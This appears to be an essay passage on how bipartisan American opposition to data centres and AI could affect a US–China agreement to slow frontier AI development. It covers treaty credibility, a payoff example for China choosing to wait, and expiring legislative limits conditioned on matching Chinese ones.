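Public opposition to AI could make an American promise to slow down more believable. After the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, Beijing has reason to fear that the next president would abandon an agreement. Strong support from voters in both parties would make withdrawal less likely and help to win the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Opposition to data centres is bipartisan, though many people who object to one near their home have no view on frontier research.

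The same opposition could give China a reason to wait. In Gan's example, an agreement is worth 1.64 to each country at the start, after the cost of monitoring. If China refuses, it gets 1.0 if America then races and 3.2 if America stops anyway. China would do better to refuse if it thought America was more than 29% likely to stop anyway. Votes against data centres fall far short of a complete stop, so the real gain from waiting would be smaller.

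Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that an American slowdown would slow China too. If so, China would gain little by delaying its own regulation. But if Chinese developers can advance without American models, the United States would lose some of its bargaining power by regulating first.

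A slowdown forced by voters might also make an agreement harder to enforce, because China has less reason to comply if it doubts that America would resume AI development after catching it cheating. Voters who had demanded the pause might oppose ending it, and American companies would have less compute for the restart if towns had refused data centres.

Congress could reduce the risk of rivals pulling ahead by passing limits on frontier research that expire on a fixed date unless China adopts matching ones. China would then lose the benefit of the American slowdown if it refused to join. Local bans on data centres can't include such a condition, because towns can't negotiate with the Chinese government.
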